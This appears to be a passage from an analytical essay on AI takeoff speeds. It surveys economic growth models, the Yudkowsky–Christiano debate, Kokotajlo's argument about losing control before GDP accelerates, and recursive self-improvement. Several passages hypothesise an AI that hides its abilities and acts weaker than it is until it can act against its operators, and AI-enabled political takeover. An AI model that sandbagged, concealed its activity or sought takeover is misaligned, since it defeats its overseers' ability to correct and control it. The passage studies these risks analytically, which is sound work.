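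The estimates depend on the share of work that machines had taken over, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them at different dates. Its answers put the share for private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and the results are sensitive to it. If automation proceeded at half the speed these answers imply, the lower bound on machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

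To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add the production of ideas. The stock of ideas, Q, grows according to

dQ/dt = q·R^λ·Q^φ, with λ = 1 and φ = −2

Here R is research spending, a fixed share of output. Because φ is negative, ideas get harder to find as Q rises. Ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and higher output pays for more research. Population grows by 1% a year, firms invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year.

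In the first of the model's two runs, AI continues the past pattern of automation in private business. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

| | AI continues the past | Everything automates like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over workers | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | about 2.5% after half a century | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
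| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income is physically impossible, so its appearance in the equations means only that growth accelerates without limit. Jones's May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), includes a later run of the fast case in which growth is 13% in 2040. Jones's summary was that growth could explode, "but slowly".

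Growth explodes in this model if a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ exceeds one. It measures how strongly ideas, automation and output reinforce each other:

Φ = [λ/(1 − φ)] × [θₗ + θₖ·s/(1 − s)]

Here s is capital's long-run share of income, and θₗ and θₖ are the percentage improvements in workers and machines from 1% more ideas (θₗ = 0.5; θₖ = 4.13 or 9.96). Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. When Φ is below one, yearly growth in income per person eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. In the slow case that is 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there.

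The slow case is close enough to the threshold that small changes can alter the result. Jones and Tonetti, whose paper is still a preliminary draft, use a capital share of about 0.36, but their own formula and listed parameter values give 0.41. That would raise Φ to about 1.1, and growth in their cautious forecast would eventually explode, though still slowly.

They also vary what happens to the last tasks. Machines may take over every task at some date, approach full automation without ever reaching it, or never manage the final 3% of tasks. In the slow case, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth then explodes if machines take over every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, if they never manage the final 3%. If this model is right, decades of steady growth would be almost no evidence about which path the economy is on.

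### When machines can make everything

The weak links disappear if machines can do every task, including building more machines. Output then depends only on the stock of machines, K, and on how much each one makes, A. If people save a fraction s of output to build machines and a fraction δ wears out each year, then

Y = A·K and dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K, so growth = s·A − δ

With saving of 0.3 and depreciation of 0.1, growth depends on A as follows.

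| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $0.33 | about 0% |
| $0.50 | 5% |
| $1 | 20% |
| $1.50 | 35% |
| $5 | 140% |

Growth can reach these rates without new inventions. When automation becomes complete, total output can continue from its old level, without a jump, while its growth rate rises from 3% to 20% or 140%. In a 2001 model of this kind, Robin Hanson found that growth would rise from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, about 40%.

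Complete automation alone doesn't guarantee fast growth, because expensive machines would make A small. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate A from the cost of a digital worker. They put the computing power of a human brain at 10^15 operations per second, which would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. Dividing investment between these workers and ordinary capital gives yearly output of about $1.50 per dollar invested. A saving rate of 20% would then produce 30% growth before depreciation.

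A brain might need ten times as much computing power, which would reduce the growth rate to about 6%. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. At the time, industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, and adding one to every digital worker would cut growth to about 7% before depreciation. Robots can work longer hours than people, and hardware prices have been halving roughly every two and a half years. But the first economy that could do without human labour might not grow quickly right away.

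Construction takes time too. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of delay, actual investment follows planned investment with an average lag of 1/η years, and growth becomes

η × [√(1 + 4sA/η) − 1]/2

They conclude that delays of a few years have little effect on whether growth becomes explosive. By the same formula, delays reduce growth more when the economy would otherwise grow faster. Without depreciation, a three-year lag cuts 30% growth to 19% and 150% growth to 56%.

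### More researchers and harder ideas

Growth from copying machines becomes faster still if machines also do research. Many economists think technology improves because more people look for ideas, while each further idea gets harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as

growth of productivity ∝ (research effort)^λ / (productivity)^φ

Here a positive φ makes progress harder, the opposite of its effect in Jones and Tonetti's equation. Estimates for the United States put λ/φ at about 0.32, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep productivity growing by 1% a year. When only people can do research, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so long-run growth depends on population growth and fades if the population stops growing.

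AI would remove that limit by letting people turn output into more researchers. Let d be the percentage rise in output from a 1% increase in everything that investment can expand, such as machines and digital workers. Growth accelerates without limit if d + 0.32 exceeds one, which means d must exceed 0.68. If doubling all these inputs doubles output, d is 1, well above the threshold. If inputs in fixed supply, such as land, account for 40% of production, d is 0.6 and growth cannot keep accelerating. Weak links make the condition harder to meet over time, because a fixed input takes a larger share of spending as everything else becomes plentiful. An economy could therefore start above the threshold and later fall below it.

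The acceleration from ideas would also be fairly gradual. With d = 1 and λ = 1, Erdil and Besiroglu's equations imply that growth becomes about 18% faster each time output doubles. If the first doubling takes three years, the next takes about two and a half and the one after that a little over two. This path would comfortably pass Christiano's doubling test. AI that mainly improves AI might cause faster acceleration, depending on how hard further AI progress becomes.

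### The Erdil and Besiroglu review

Erdil and Besiroglu use these models to ask whether AI that can replace most or all human labour would cause explosive growth. They count growth as explosive only if output rises 30% above its previous peak, which excludes a rebound from a slump. Their first argument in favour is that digital researchers would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. The second is that digital workers would multiply quickly even without new ideas. The third is that the one-time gain from automating most tasks could be large enough to cause explosive growth for a while, even if some tasks still require people. They consider this last argument weaker than the others because the gain could be spread over many decades.

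They also estimate the chance that each of nine objections would block explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance of blocking it | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation stops AI's use | 10–33% | States would give up vast wealth and military power |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Use of land and energy could grow about a hundredfold |
| Automation spreads slowly | 10–33% | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
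| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | Large gains remain from the other tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Agencies would improve their methods |
| Research becomes too hard | 1–10% | Digital workers could be enough by themselves |
| People prefer human services | 1–10% | Few tasks have value only when humans do them |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
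| Physics limits growth | 1–10% | The limits are still far away |

They cite Yudkowsky's conversation with Christiano as one source of the argument about regulation. They reply that England restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers carried workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. These precedents are a reasonable guide to whether bans last for a century, but they don't show that governments can't delay AI for ten years. A delay of that length could keep growth near its trend while AI systems become much more capable.

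On land and energy, they point out that built-up land covers only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable area and that humans use a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Output could grow by 30% a year for more than seventeen years before it had increased a hundredfold. For the first few years, though, how fast people can build power stations and factories matters more than the ultimate limits. Their best precedent is China, which sustained about 10% growth and reached about 15% in a single year. They think AI could help to double that peak rate. No large economy has grown that fast, so this is one of the less certain steps in their argument.

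The strength of the objection about human services depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose people insist that humans do a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity is one third. Making the other tasks free would still raise output eightfold if the displaced workers moved into those services, and growth would reach 30% a year if this happened within about eight years. If humans kept only 5 to 10% of tasks and the elasticity were 0.7, which Erdil and Besiroglu find more realistic, output would rise by a factor of thousands. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, which is even lower than the one third that Erdil and Besiroglu call conservative. There is a similar disagreement over the argument about statistics, since Trammell showed that new, slow-growing goods could hold down measured growth even if statistical agencies made no errors.

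Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if human-level AI arrives this century, and they call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. If the nine objections were independent, and the first five each had a 20% chance of succeeding and the other four a 5% chance, the chance that none would succeed would be only about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the objections tend to hold or fail together. For instance, AI systems that are very good at solving problems would probably get around several bottlenecks at once. This supports a figure above 27%, though how far above is a matter of judgement.

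### Later critics and replies

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to their different views of how much weak links limit growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's elasticity will stop mattering once the weak links no longer consist of human labour. It predicts that robots will match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030 and that world growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. It suggests that the Stanford model would give similar results if Jones and Tonetti used these dates.

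He is right that their slow forecast depends on people remaining essential. Their data on individual industries end between 2017 and 2021, and their data for all private business end in 2023, so they could have missed a recent change. But to reach his own dates, he also assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will extend to physical work and that ordinary engineering will solve the remaining problems with robot hardware. He accepts that energy and other inputs will limit growth after 2030. A low elasticity would also make those shortages slow growth more, so it would still matter after robots replaced workers.

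Other economists have built models with a wider range of outcomes. A 2020 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek covers everything from a modest acceleration to infinite output in finite time. Jones and Tonetti list Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model and Korinek's later work with Donghyun Suh among the studies in which automating both goods and ideas could make growth explode. At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points. Both estimates are for a decade of partial automation, so they don't conflict with models in which growth explodes once automation is complete.

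### How suddenly growth would change

Whether growth breaks sharply from its trend depends on how close automation comes to being complete, how fast the last tasks are automated, and how quickly the machines to do them can be built. Erdil and Besiroglu show that even a constant pace of automation produces most of its growth near the end. This would happen, for example, if AI made one percentage point of today's tasks free every year, σ were 0.5, and all freed inputs moved to the remaining tasks.

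| Share of tasks that still need people | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 2% | 300% |

Growth takes fifty years to rise from 2% to 4% and another thirty to reach 11%, then rises steeply in the last twenty. This path passes the doubling test because output more than doubles in the four years after people's share of tasks falls to 10%, well before it first doubles in a single year. If automation stopped for good with people still doing 10% of tasks, growth would stop accelerating and eventually fall back towards the rate at which people improve.

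Suppose instead that a general system learns to do the last 20% of tasks within one year. Output has risen by only 44% in the previous four years, so the world has not yet had a four-year doubling. The formula gives unlimited output, but the machines must be built first, so the speed of construction limits growth. If each dollar of machines makes $1 of output a year, growth jumps to 20%. That is a sharp break in the trend, but output still doubles over four years before it could double in one. If each dollar of machines makes $5 a year and there are no delays, output doubles within a year, which fails Christiano's test. A three-year lag in investment would stretch that first doubling to more than a year.

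In these terms, Yudkowsky's nanosystem would suddenly take over the last human tasks, with enormous output per machine and construction times of hours or days. Bottleneck models don't rule this out, because economists estimate the models' parameters from economies in which people build and run the machines. The models do show that a sudden gain in ability would not double output within a year unless machines could also multiply very quickly.

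Growth models give little reason to rule out an abrupt end. In the working paper that accompanies his talk, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its dangers sooner, because raising output requires strengthening nearly every link, while breaking just one can do enormous damage. His example is someone who misuses an AI system with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

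## Whether weaker AI systems would raise world output first

Growth models describe how output changes as machines take over more tasks, but economists have to assume how fast machines take them over. Output has time to respond if AI systems spend years able to do half of all work, but not if they go from minor uses to nearly all work within months. Christiano expects such a period of years because he thinks the precursors of a general system (weaker systems that share most of its technology) would already be extremely valuable. Yudkowsky thinks precursors could add very little to output.

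### Christiano's argument from precursors

In his 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano reasons roughly as follows.

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will probably build a slightly less capable one.
2. The less capable system would be almost as useful. It would bring nearly as much growth and nearly as much military power.
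3. Firms and governments compete for such gains, so one of them will build it as soon as it becomes possible.
4. World output will therefore accelerate before a general system exists.

Christiano claims that if a company can raise a sum X to train a system that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising X/2 six months earlier for a system that could "merely radically transform the world", and collecting six months of enormous profits. If X is $10 billion, the earlier investor spends $5 billion and breaks even by earning that much in six months. Christiano applies the same argument to war, saying that anyone whose system would give them overwhelming military power should expect a rival to have spent less, earlier, on a system good enough to take their assets.

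But the doubling test requires much more than six months of profits. Four years is eight six-month periods, so if the halving rule held throughout, the system at the start of a four-year doubling would cost X/256. For a $10 billion general system, that is about $39 million. The later system would also benefit from better methods and cheaper chips, so the real ratio could be quite different. Still, Christiano's argument depends on a long series of valuable precursors, and the X/2 example provides only the last one.

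He also told Yudkowsky roughly what would count against his view. He would be surprised if someone spent $1 billion on a technology and then earned $100 billion a year, and more surprised if they spent $100 million and took over the world. He would not be very surprised if an industry spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year.

### When a small part of output grows fast

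Christiano expects AI to improve gradually in each field until its output matches that of people. Around that point, growth in total output changes fairly quickly, because AI's output is growing much faster than people's. He guessed that AI's impact would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

A simple calculation shows how this would look in world output. Suppose people produce 99.9% of output and their part grows by 3% a year. AI produces the other 0.1%, and its part is multiplied by m every year. After t years, output is

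Y = 0.999 × 1.03^t + 0.001 × m^t

| Year | AI's share if it doubles yearly | Total growth | AI's share if it grows tenfold yearly | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 1% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 48% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 90% | 430% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 99% | 810% |
| 8 | 17% | 12% | over 99% | 900% |
| 10 | 43% | 30% | over 99% | 900% |

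If AI starts at 0.1% of world output and its part doubles every year, nobody could detect its effect in the growth figures for the first four years. Growth then rises to about 4% in year 5, 12% in year 8 and 30% in year 10, though AI's own growth rate never changes. AI needs about ten doublings to reach half of output. At one doubling a year, people would see several years of unusual growth before that point. At one doubling a month, AI would get there in about ten months, and annual statistics would give almost no warning.

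If AI output doubles every year, world output completes its first four-year doubling shortly after year 10. Its growth rate then approaches 100% a year without reaching it, so world output doubles within a single year only if AI growth later speeds up. This path would easily pass Christiano's test.

The tenfold path is harder to classify because its first four-year doubling ends during its first one-year doubling. The four-year doubling ends about 2.9 years after the start, while the one-year doubling runs from about 2.1 to 3.1 years. Christiano wrote only that the four-year doubling would come "before the first 1 year interval". Kokotajlo's wording is "before the start of" that interval, and the path fails that test. It passes if we count only whole calendar years, because output more than doubles in the four years to the end of year 3, and year 4 is the first calendar year in which it doubles.

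Under the strict wording of the test, a path passes only if AI's part of output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year. AI's starting share affects when growth accelerates but not whether the path passes. If AI's part grows tenfold a year, the path fails, but people would still see a year of 12% growth before the year of 80% growth. A path that fails the test can therefore still give about a year of warning.

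These figures assume that AI's output simply adds to everyone else's. If AI needs scarce human work or equipment, or if the price of what it makes collapses, total growth will be lower. The figures also assume that the value of AI's output rises smoothly, which Yudkowsky disputes.

### Similar technology with very different effects

Yudkowsky accepts that advanced AI will have precursors but denies that they must be nearly as useful. He argues that a system built on 19 of the 20 key ideas behind a later one need not have 95% of its ability, or even 10% of its effect. He says that no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin used 95% of its ideas and carried 10% as many transactions, and that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He makes the same point with chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but little of its effect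 on the world.

A small gain in an AI system's ability can change its behaviour a lot. A system that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing, because they would probably catch it. A slightly better system could hide everything and would have good reason to act. Astral Codex Ten gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a system has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year, during which it adds less to output than it could.

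AI developers may also hold back. Yudkowsky thinks a sensible developer would avoid transforming the economy until it could also stop anyone else from building a fatal AI system.

Christiano replied that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the final one, though he has no strong view about what fraction of the technology a precursor contains. Developers try to make their systems useful, so if a simple change would make a product ten times better, he expects them to find it early. He added that if a system able to end the world can appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too.

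Bitcoin and Amazon are limited evidence about total output, which is what Christiano forecasts, because both did well in markets where the leader takes most of the business. In such markets, a slightly worse rival may earn little even while the whole market grows smoothly. Yudkowsky partly grants this point, since he allows that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. His example is a superhuman translation system that earns a lot for six months without doubling world output.

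The argument about hiding is better, but it applies only to systems that already understand their situation and plan around it. Weaker systems that don't plan this way would have no reason to hold back, so they would still raise output first if they were useful and people could deploy them.

### Whether generality arrives all at once

Yudkowsky's other reason to expect a gap is that general ability may arrive all at once. A system might learn a few skills well for years, then cross some threshold and become able to learn almost anything.

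Christiano answers that if generality is so useful, designers will try to get it as early as possible, even if the systems are slower or more expensive. The first general systems would then be weak, and people would have time to use them before much stronger ones arrived.

Yudkowsky finds this plausible but says Christiano's forecast requires more. It needs AI general enough to double world output in four years, and it needs those years to pass without anyone ending the world by scaling that AI up or finding a better design. Once a weak general system works, he argues, its developers can run it on a hundred times as much computing power, which evolution could not do with a brain. The system might also start with skills early humans lacked, such as writing code.

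How easily developers could use a hundred times as much computing power depends on what they already spend. If the first general system is a $10 million experiment, the increase costs about $1 billion, which a large company can find quickly. If it is a $10 billion project, the increase costs $1 trillion. Christiano expects the second situation, or something close to it. He conceded that his view becomes more like Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumps from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

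A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires world output to double over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, which is hard to reconcile with expecting a general system to transform the economy within a few years. For example, if the first one-year doubling began in January 2031, the four-year doubling would have to begin by January 2027, and world growth would have to average 19% a year over those four years.

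### Paths that few people have funded

Christiano thinks sudden leaps mostly happen in fields that have had little investment. He attributes the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, largely to a big laboratory entering a field of small teams. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected trillions later. With that much money at stake, he thinks the leading projects will already have made the easy improvements. In his scenario, Google and its peers might account for 10 to 20% of the American economy, so AI could have a large effect on output even if only a few companies used it heavily.

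Yudkowsky objects that heavy spending on AI in general doesn't mean heavy spending on the path that matters. Investors could put a trillion dollars into AI while one group spends $1 billion on the decisive idea before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. He says Christiano assumes a world without what the investor Peter Thiel calls "secrets", valuable things that people could find out but that few believe exist. In such a world, investors would have calculated the profits from fast vaccines in advance, and factories would have been ready before Covid-19.

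He accepts that the path to a general system might not be neglected, and might instead consist of many small improvements made by the mainstream of the industry, as in chipmaking. But he points out that even chipmaking has had clear leaders, first Intel and later TSMC.

Christiano replies that AI research doesn't divide so neatly. A technique that helps with general problem-solving should also improve the products firms already sell, so firms have a reason to pay for it. This reply looks stronger now that general-purpose language models have become the industry's main product, although a different design could still overtake them. It is more convincing for large improvements than for small ones, because firms may ignore an idea that does little for today's products. Yudkowsky allows that the decisive technology might first do well on tasks few people care about.

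### Regulation as a barrier to growth

Christiano asked why, on Yudkowsky's view, no precursor to advanced AI would suddenly earn a fortune. Yudkowsky's answer is largely about regulation. He thinks the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. He says there was no point in improving e-gold, an earlier digital currency, by 10%, because it was already illegal, and that Bitcoin succeeded because regulators could not stop it in time.

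He argues that rules account for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and that much new housing is illegal to build. Governments that wanted to double output could already open their borders and permit construction. Flawless machine translation would not remove these restrictions, and language is only one of the barriers to trade and migration.

In Yudkowsky's transport example, the company that is about to end the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would take a few years to approve it, and everyone would die before they did. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would probably already be common, so the question is whether companies could add the latest improvements to cars on the road. Waymo was already running a pilot taxi service in 2021. If companies could send better software to millions of approved cars, a new advance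 might affect output much sooner than in Yudkowsky's example.

Eli Dourado makes a less dramatic version of the argument in *Heretical thoughts on AI*. He is doubtful about growth because he thinks rules and politics limit output in several large sectors more than a lack of intelligence does. One reader replied that some poorer Eastern European countries are only now setting up data collection and models that will help them collect taxes and stabilise their property markets. Such countries may have a lot to gain, but they also show how slowly useful tools can spread. The obstacles Dourado describes could limit growth for decades, whereas those Yudkowsky describes would do so only until an AI system could bypass them.

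Christiano, when asked where AI could still transform the economy, listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thinks some governments will refuse to build these things but doubts that all of them will. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries all reject open borders and that their regulators tend to make the same mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because, at least in the short run, a country that bans migration loses less to its rivals than one that bans automated factories.

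The researcher Carl Shulman considered the question sector by sector in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, another transcript from the same series. He noted that American manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars and that the law already permits robotic factories. The main limit is how many tasks robots can do cheaply enough, which is why Tesla gave up its plans for more fully automated plants. Companies can also build new factories in friendly places. He found few legal obstacles to software for farm machinery and food processing, or to automating warehouses in the logistics industry, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky doubted that this kind of reasoning would have predicted the recent past well.

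Shulman's survey shows that regulation leaves some sectors open, but those sectors would have to grow very fast to raise total growth much. Suppose half of world output comes from blocked sectors that grow by 3% a year. For total output to grow by 10% in a year, the open half must grow by 17%. For total output to double in four years, the open half must grow by about 30% a year, reaching 2.9 times its initial size. These figures assume constant relative prices. If the open sectors' goods became much cheaper, their weight in real GDP would fall and they would have to grow faster.

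The same arithmetic applies to countries. If countries with a fifth of world output welcome AI and the rest keep growing at 3% a year, the welcoming countries would have to grow 38% in a year for world output to grow 10%, and 53% a year for it to double in four years. No large economy has come close to either rate, so a few small countries would not be enough at first. But at 53% a year, the welcoming countries would produce more than half of world output after four years, and the others would have a strong reason to copy them.

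Investment in AI could raise output before its products do. Christiano described a world in which Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research and chipmakers bid up the price of their inputs. Yudkowsky granted that this spending might raise world output by hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That is less than 1% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. He also noted that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in value with little effect on housing or steel.

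Regulation could also produce the sudden change that Christiano normally considers unlikely. He said a fast takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research for a time, and then one day became willing. Abilities would build up unused, and their effects would arrive together. The longer rules keep useful systems from being used, the less world output reflects what those systems could do.

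### Losing control before output accelerates

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people could well pass the point of no return before growth in world output speeds up. His argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI ability or a secret path.

His reasoning is about lags. Suppose AI systems gain the abilities needed to speed up growth in year a, and those abilities take L years to affect world output. Suppose they gain the abilities needed to push people past the point of no return in year b, and this takes l years. People lose control first if

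b + l < a + L

For instance, systems that could transform the economy might arrive in 2030 and need six years to spread. Systems that could defeat their opponents might arrive in 2033 and need one year to do so. In that case, people would lose control in 2034, two years before growth sped up, even though the economically useful systems arrived first.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect a long delay before AI speeds up the whole economy and a short delay before it enables a political takeover. Speeding up the economy means designing and testing many new products, building factories and competing with established firms. A takeover might need only one very capable system, which could be worth $1 million a day to a political faction. An AI system with the wrong goals might only have to support officials who already thought safety researchers were too anxious.

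People could also pass the point of no return without a scheming AI system. A company or government that dismisses the risk might use its AI tools to win the argument. Persuasion software might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safeguards. Rival powers might keep their best AI secret, so that it had little effect on trade while the danger grew. Or AI might speed up research so much that laboratories built something far more dangerous before the previous invention reached the market.

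He adds that the skills that matter may arrive together, in which case AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, and GDP gives little warning. They may also arrive separately, with the skills needed for a takeover coming before or after those that raise output. He concludes that GDP is only loosely related to the danger, and he doesn't claim to have shown which comes first.

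Kokotajlo would therefore stop using GDP to define a slow takeoff. He would instead ask whether, before the point of no return, people have had smaller failures to learn from and take the risk seriously. He would also ask whether there are many different AI systems spread among many projects, and whether new technology has already made the world strange. These conditions matter more for safety than the growth rate does, but they are harder to measure and much harder to bet on.

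One objection he considers is that GDP is at least concrete, and any substitute will also be imperfect. He replies that it is better to measure the right thing, even vaguely, and that researchers can find better indicators than GDP. Another objection is that major commercial uses of AI should come before the point of no return, so their absence is evidence that it isn't close. He partly agrees, and thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better guide than GDP.

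The third argument, that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can take over and so some of the useful ones should come first, is harder to answer. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up growth might require automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then the automated tasks might include enough for AI to take over. But automating 30% of tasks would noticeably raise output. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and unlimited machine work, output would rise by 43% if the people and equipment freed from those tasks stayed idle, and would double if they moved to other tasks. Spread over ten years, that would add between 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points a year to growth. Kokotajlo's reply is strongest if AI gains these abilities within a year or two and firms take longer to use them.

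Christiano has questioned that lag. He expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a much better one arrived. His argument is more plausible for software than for products that need new factories, and world output would have to rise in both kinds of product to double in four years.

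Kokotajlo also cites European colonial conquest, much of which came before world growth accelerated. In the comments on a forum copy of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, readers discussed whether growth had already picked up before 1700. One of them suggested a modern parallel, in which a pandemic or economic crisis depresses output and the economy then doubles in seven years, with many new technologies involved. Economists could still reasonably call this catch-up growth and noise until about the fifth year, when output would be roughly 64% higher. So even if growth accelerates before people lose control, they may spend years arguing about whether it has.

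## Feedback in AI research and whether it has a threshold

The gap between useful and dangerous AI systems might be short because AI systems can help build their successors. Better systems speed up AI research, which produces still better systems, and at some point this process might sustain its own acceleration. Researchers often call this recursive self-improvement.

### The nuclear pile

In his 2018 essay, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that even simple models of such feedback don't change as gradually as this suggests. He compared it to a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The pile's multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. Yudkowsky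 pointed out that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different behaviour.

| Generations | Activity at a factor of 0.999 | Activity at a factor of 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 times the start | 1.11 times |
| 1,000 | 0.37 times | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 times | 22,000 times |

How abrupt this looks depends on how long a generation lasts. Ten thousand generations take 17 minutes if each lasts a tenth of a second, and 5,000 years if each lasts six months. With six-month generations, activity would take almost 350 years to double at a factor of 1.001, so feedback could transform AI within a few years only if the factor were far above one. At 1.5, for example, activity would double about every ten months. Yudkowsky expects the step from mediocre to great self-improvement to take much less time than that, perhaps a month or even an hour.

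A pile below the threshold also amplifies neutrons from an outside source. If the source supplies the same number every generation and the factor is k, activity settles at 1/(1 − k) times the source. That is twice the source when k is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99. In AI research, the outside source is the work of human researchers and the growth of computing power. If the feedback strength rises slowly towards one, progress should therefore speed up a lot before it becomes self-sustaining. But activity takes longer to settle as k approaches one, so a quick rise through the threshold would give much less warning.

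### Loops as products of elasticities

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the feedback using quantities that AI companies could measure. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. For instance, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 on a standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

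Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI systems, C, which help to find it. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, meaning the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the loops together. If Ȧ is the rate at which research adds to A, progress sustains its own acceleration when

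ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Suppose a 1% rise in A directly raises Ȧ by 0.4% and also raises C by 2%, while a 1% rise in C raises Ȧ by 0.2%. The total effect on Ȧ is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8%, so the growth rate of A falls over time unless people add more researchers or computing power. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.2 rose to 0.35, the total would be 1.1% and growth would speed up without them.

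In this model, progress could slow down even if AI did all AI research, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI improves. So the model does not support the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

The elasticities can also change. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, which would produce a spurt that lasts until the other parts become bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues also say that shortages of human judgement, data, and chips for experiments could weaken the loop.

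### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

To estimate the strength of the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three factors:

feedback strength = return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that efficiency and inputs both tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle factor, which is how much each extra point on the index raises research effort. The product exceeds one if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

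Cunningham and colleagues then roughly compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold and implies a feedback strength of about 0.6. They think the true gain was smaller, but that each point now adds more to research than it used to, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

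This result depends heavily on the first factor. Their paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the table keeps their other numbers fixed.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain per point needed to pass the threshold | Feedback strength at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times (the largest runs) | 18% | 0.5 |
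| 3 times (their choice) | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 7% | 1.2 |

At the highest estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would reduce the loop's strength again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it can't yet establish whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

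### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

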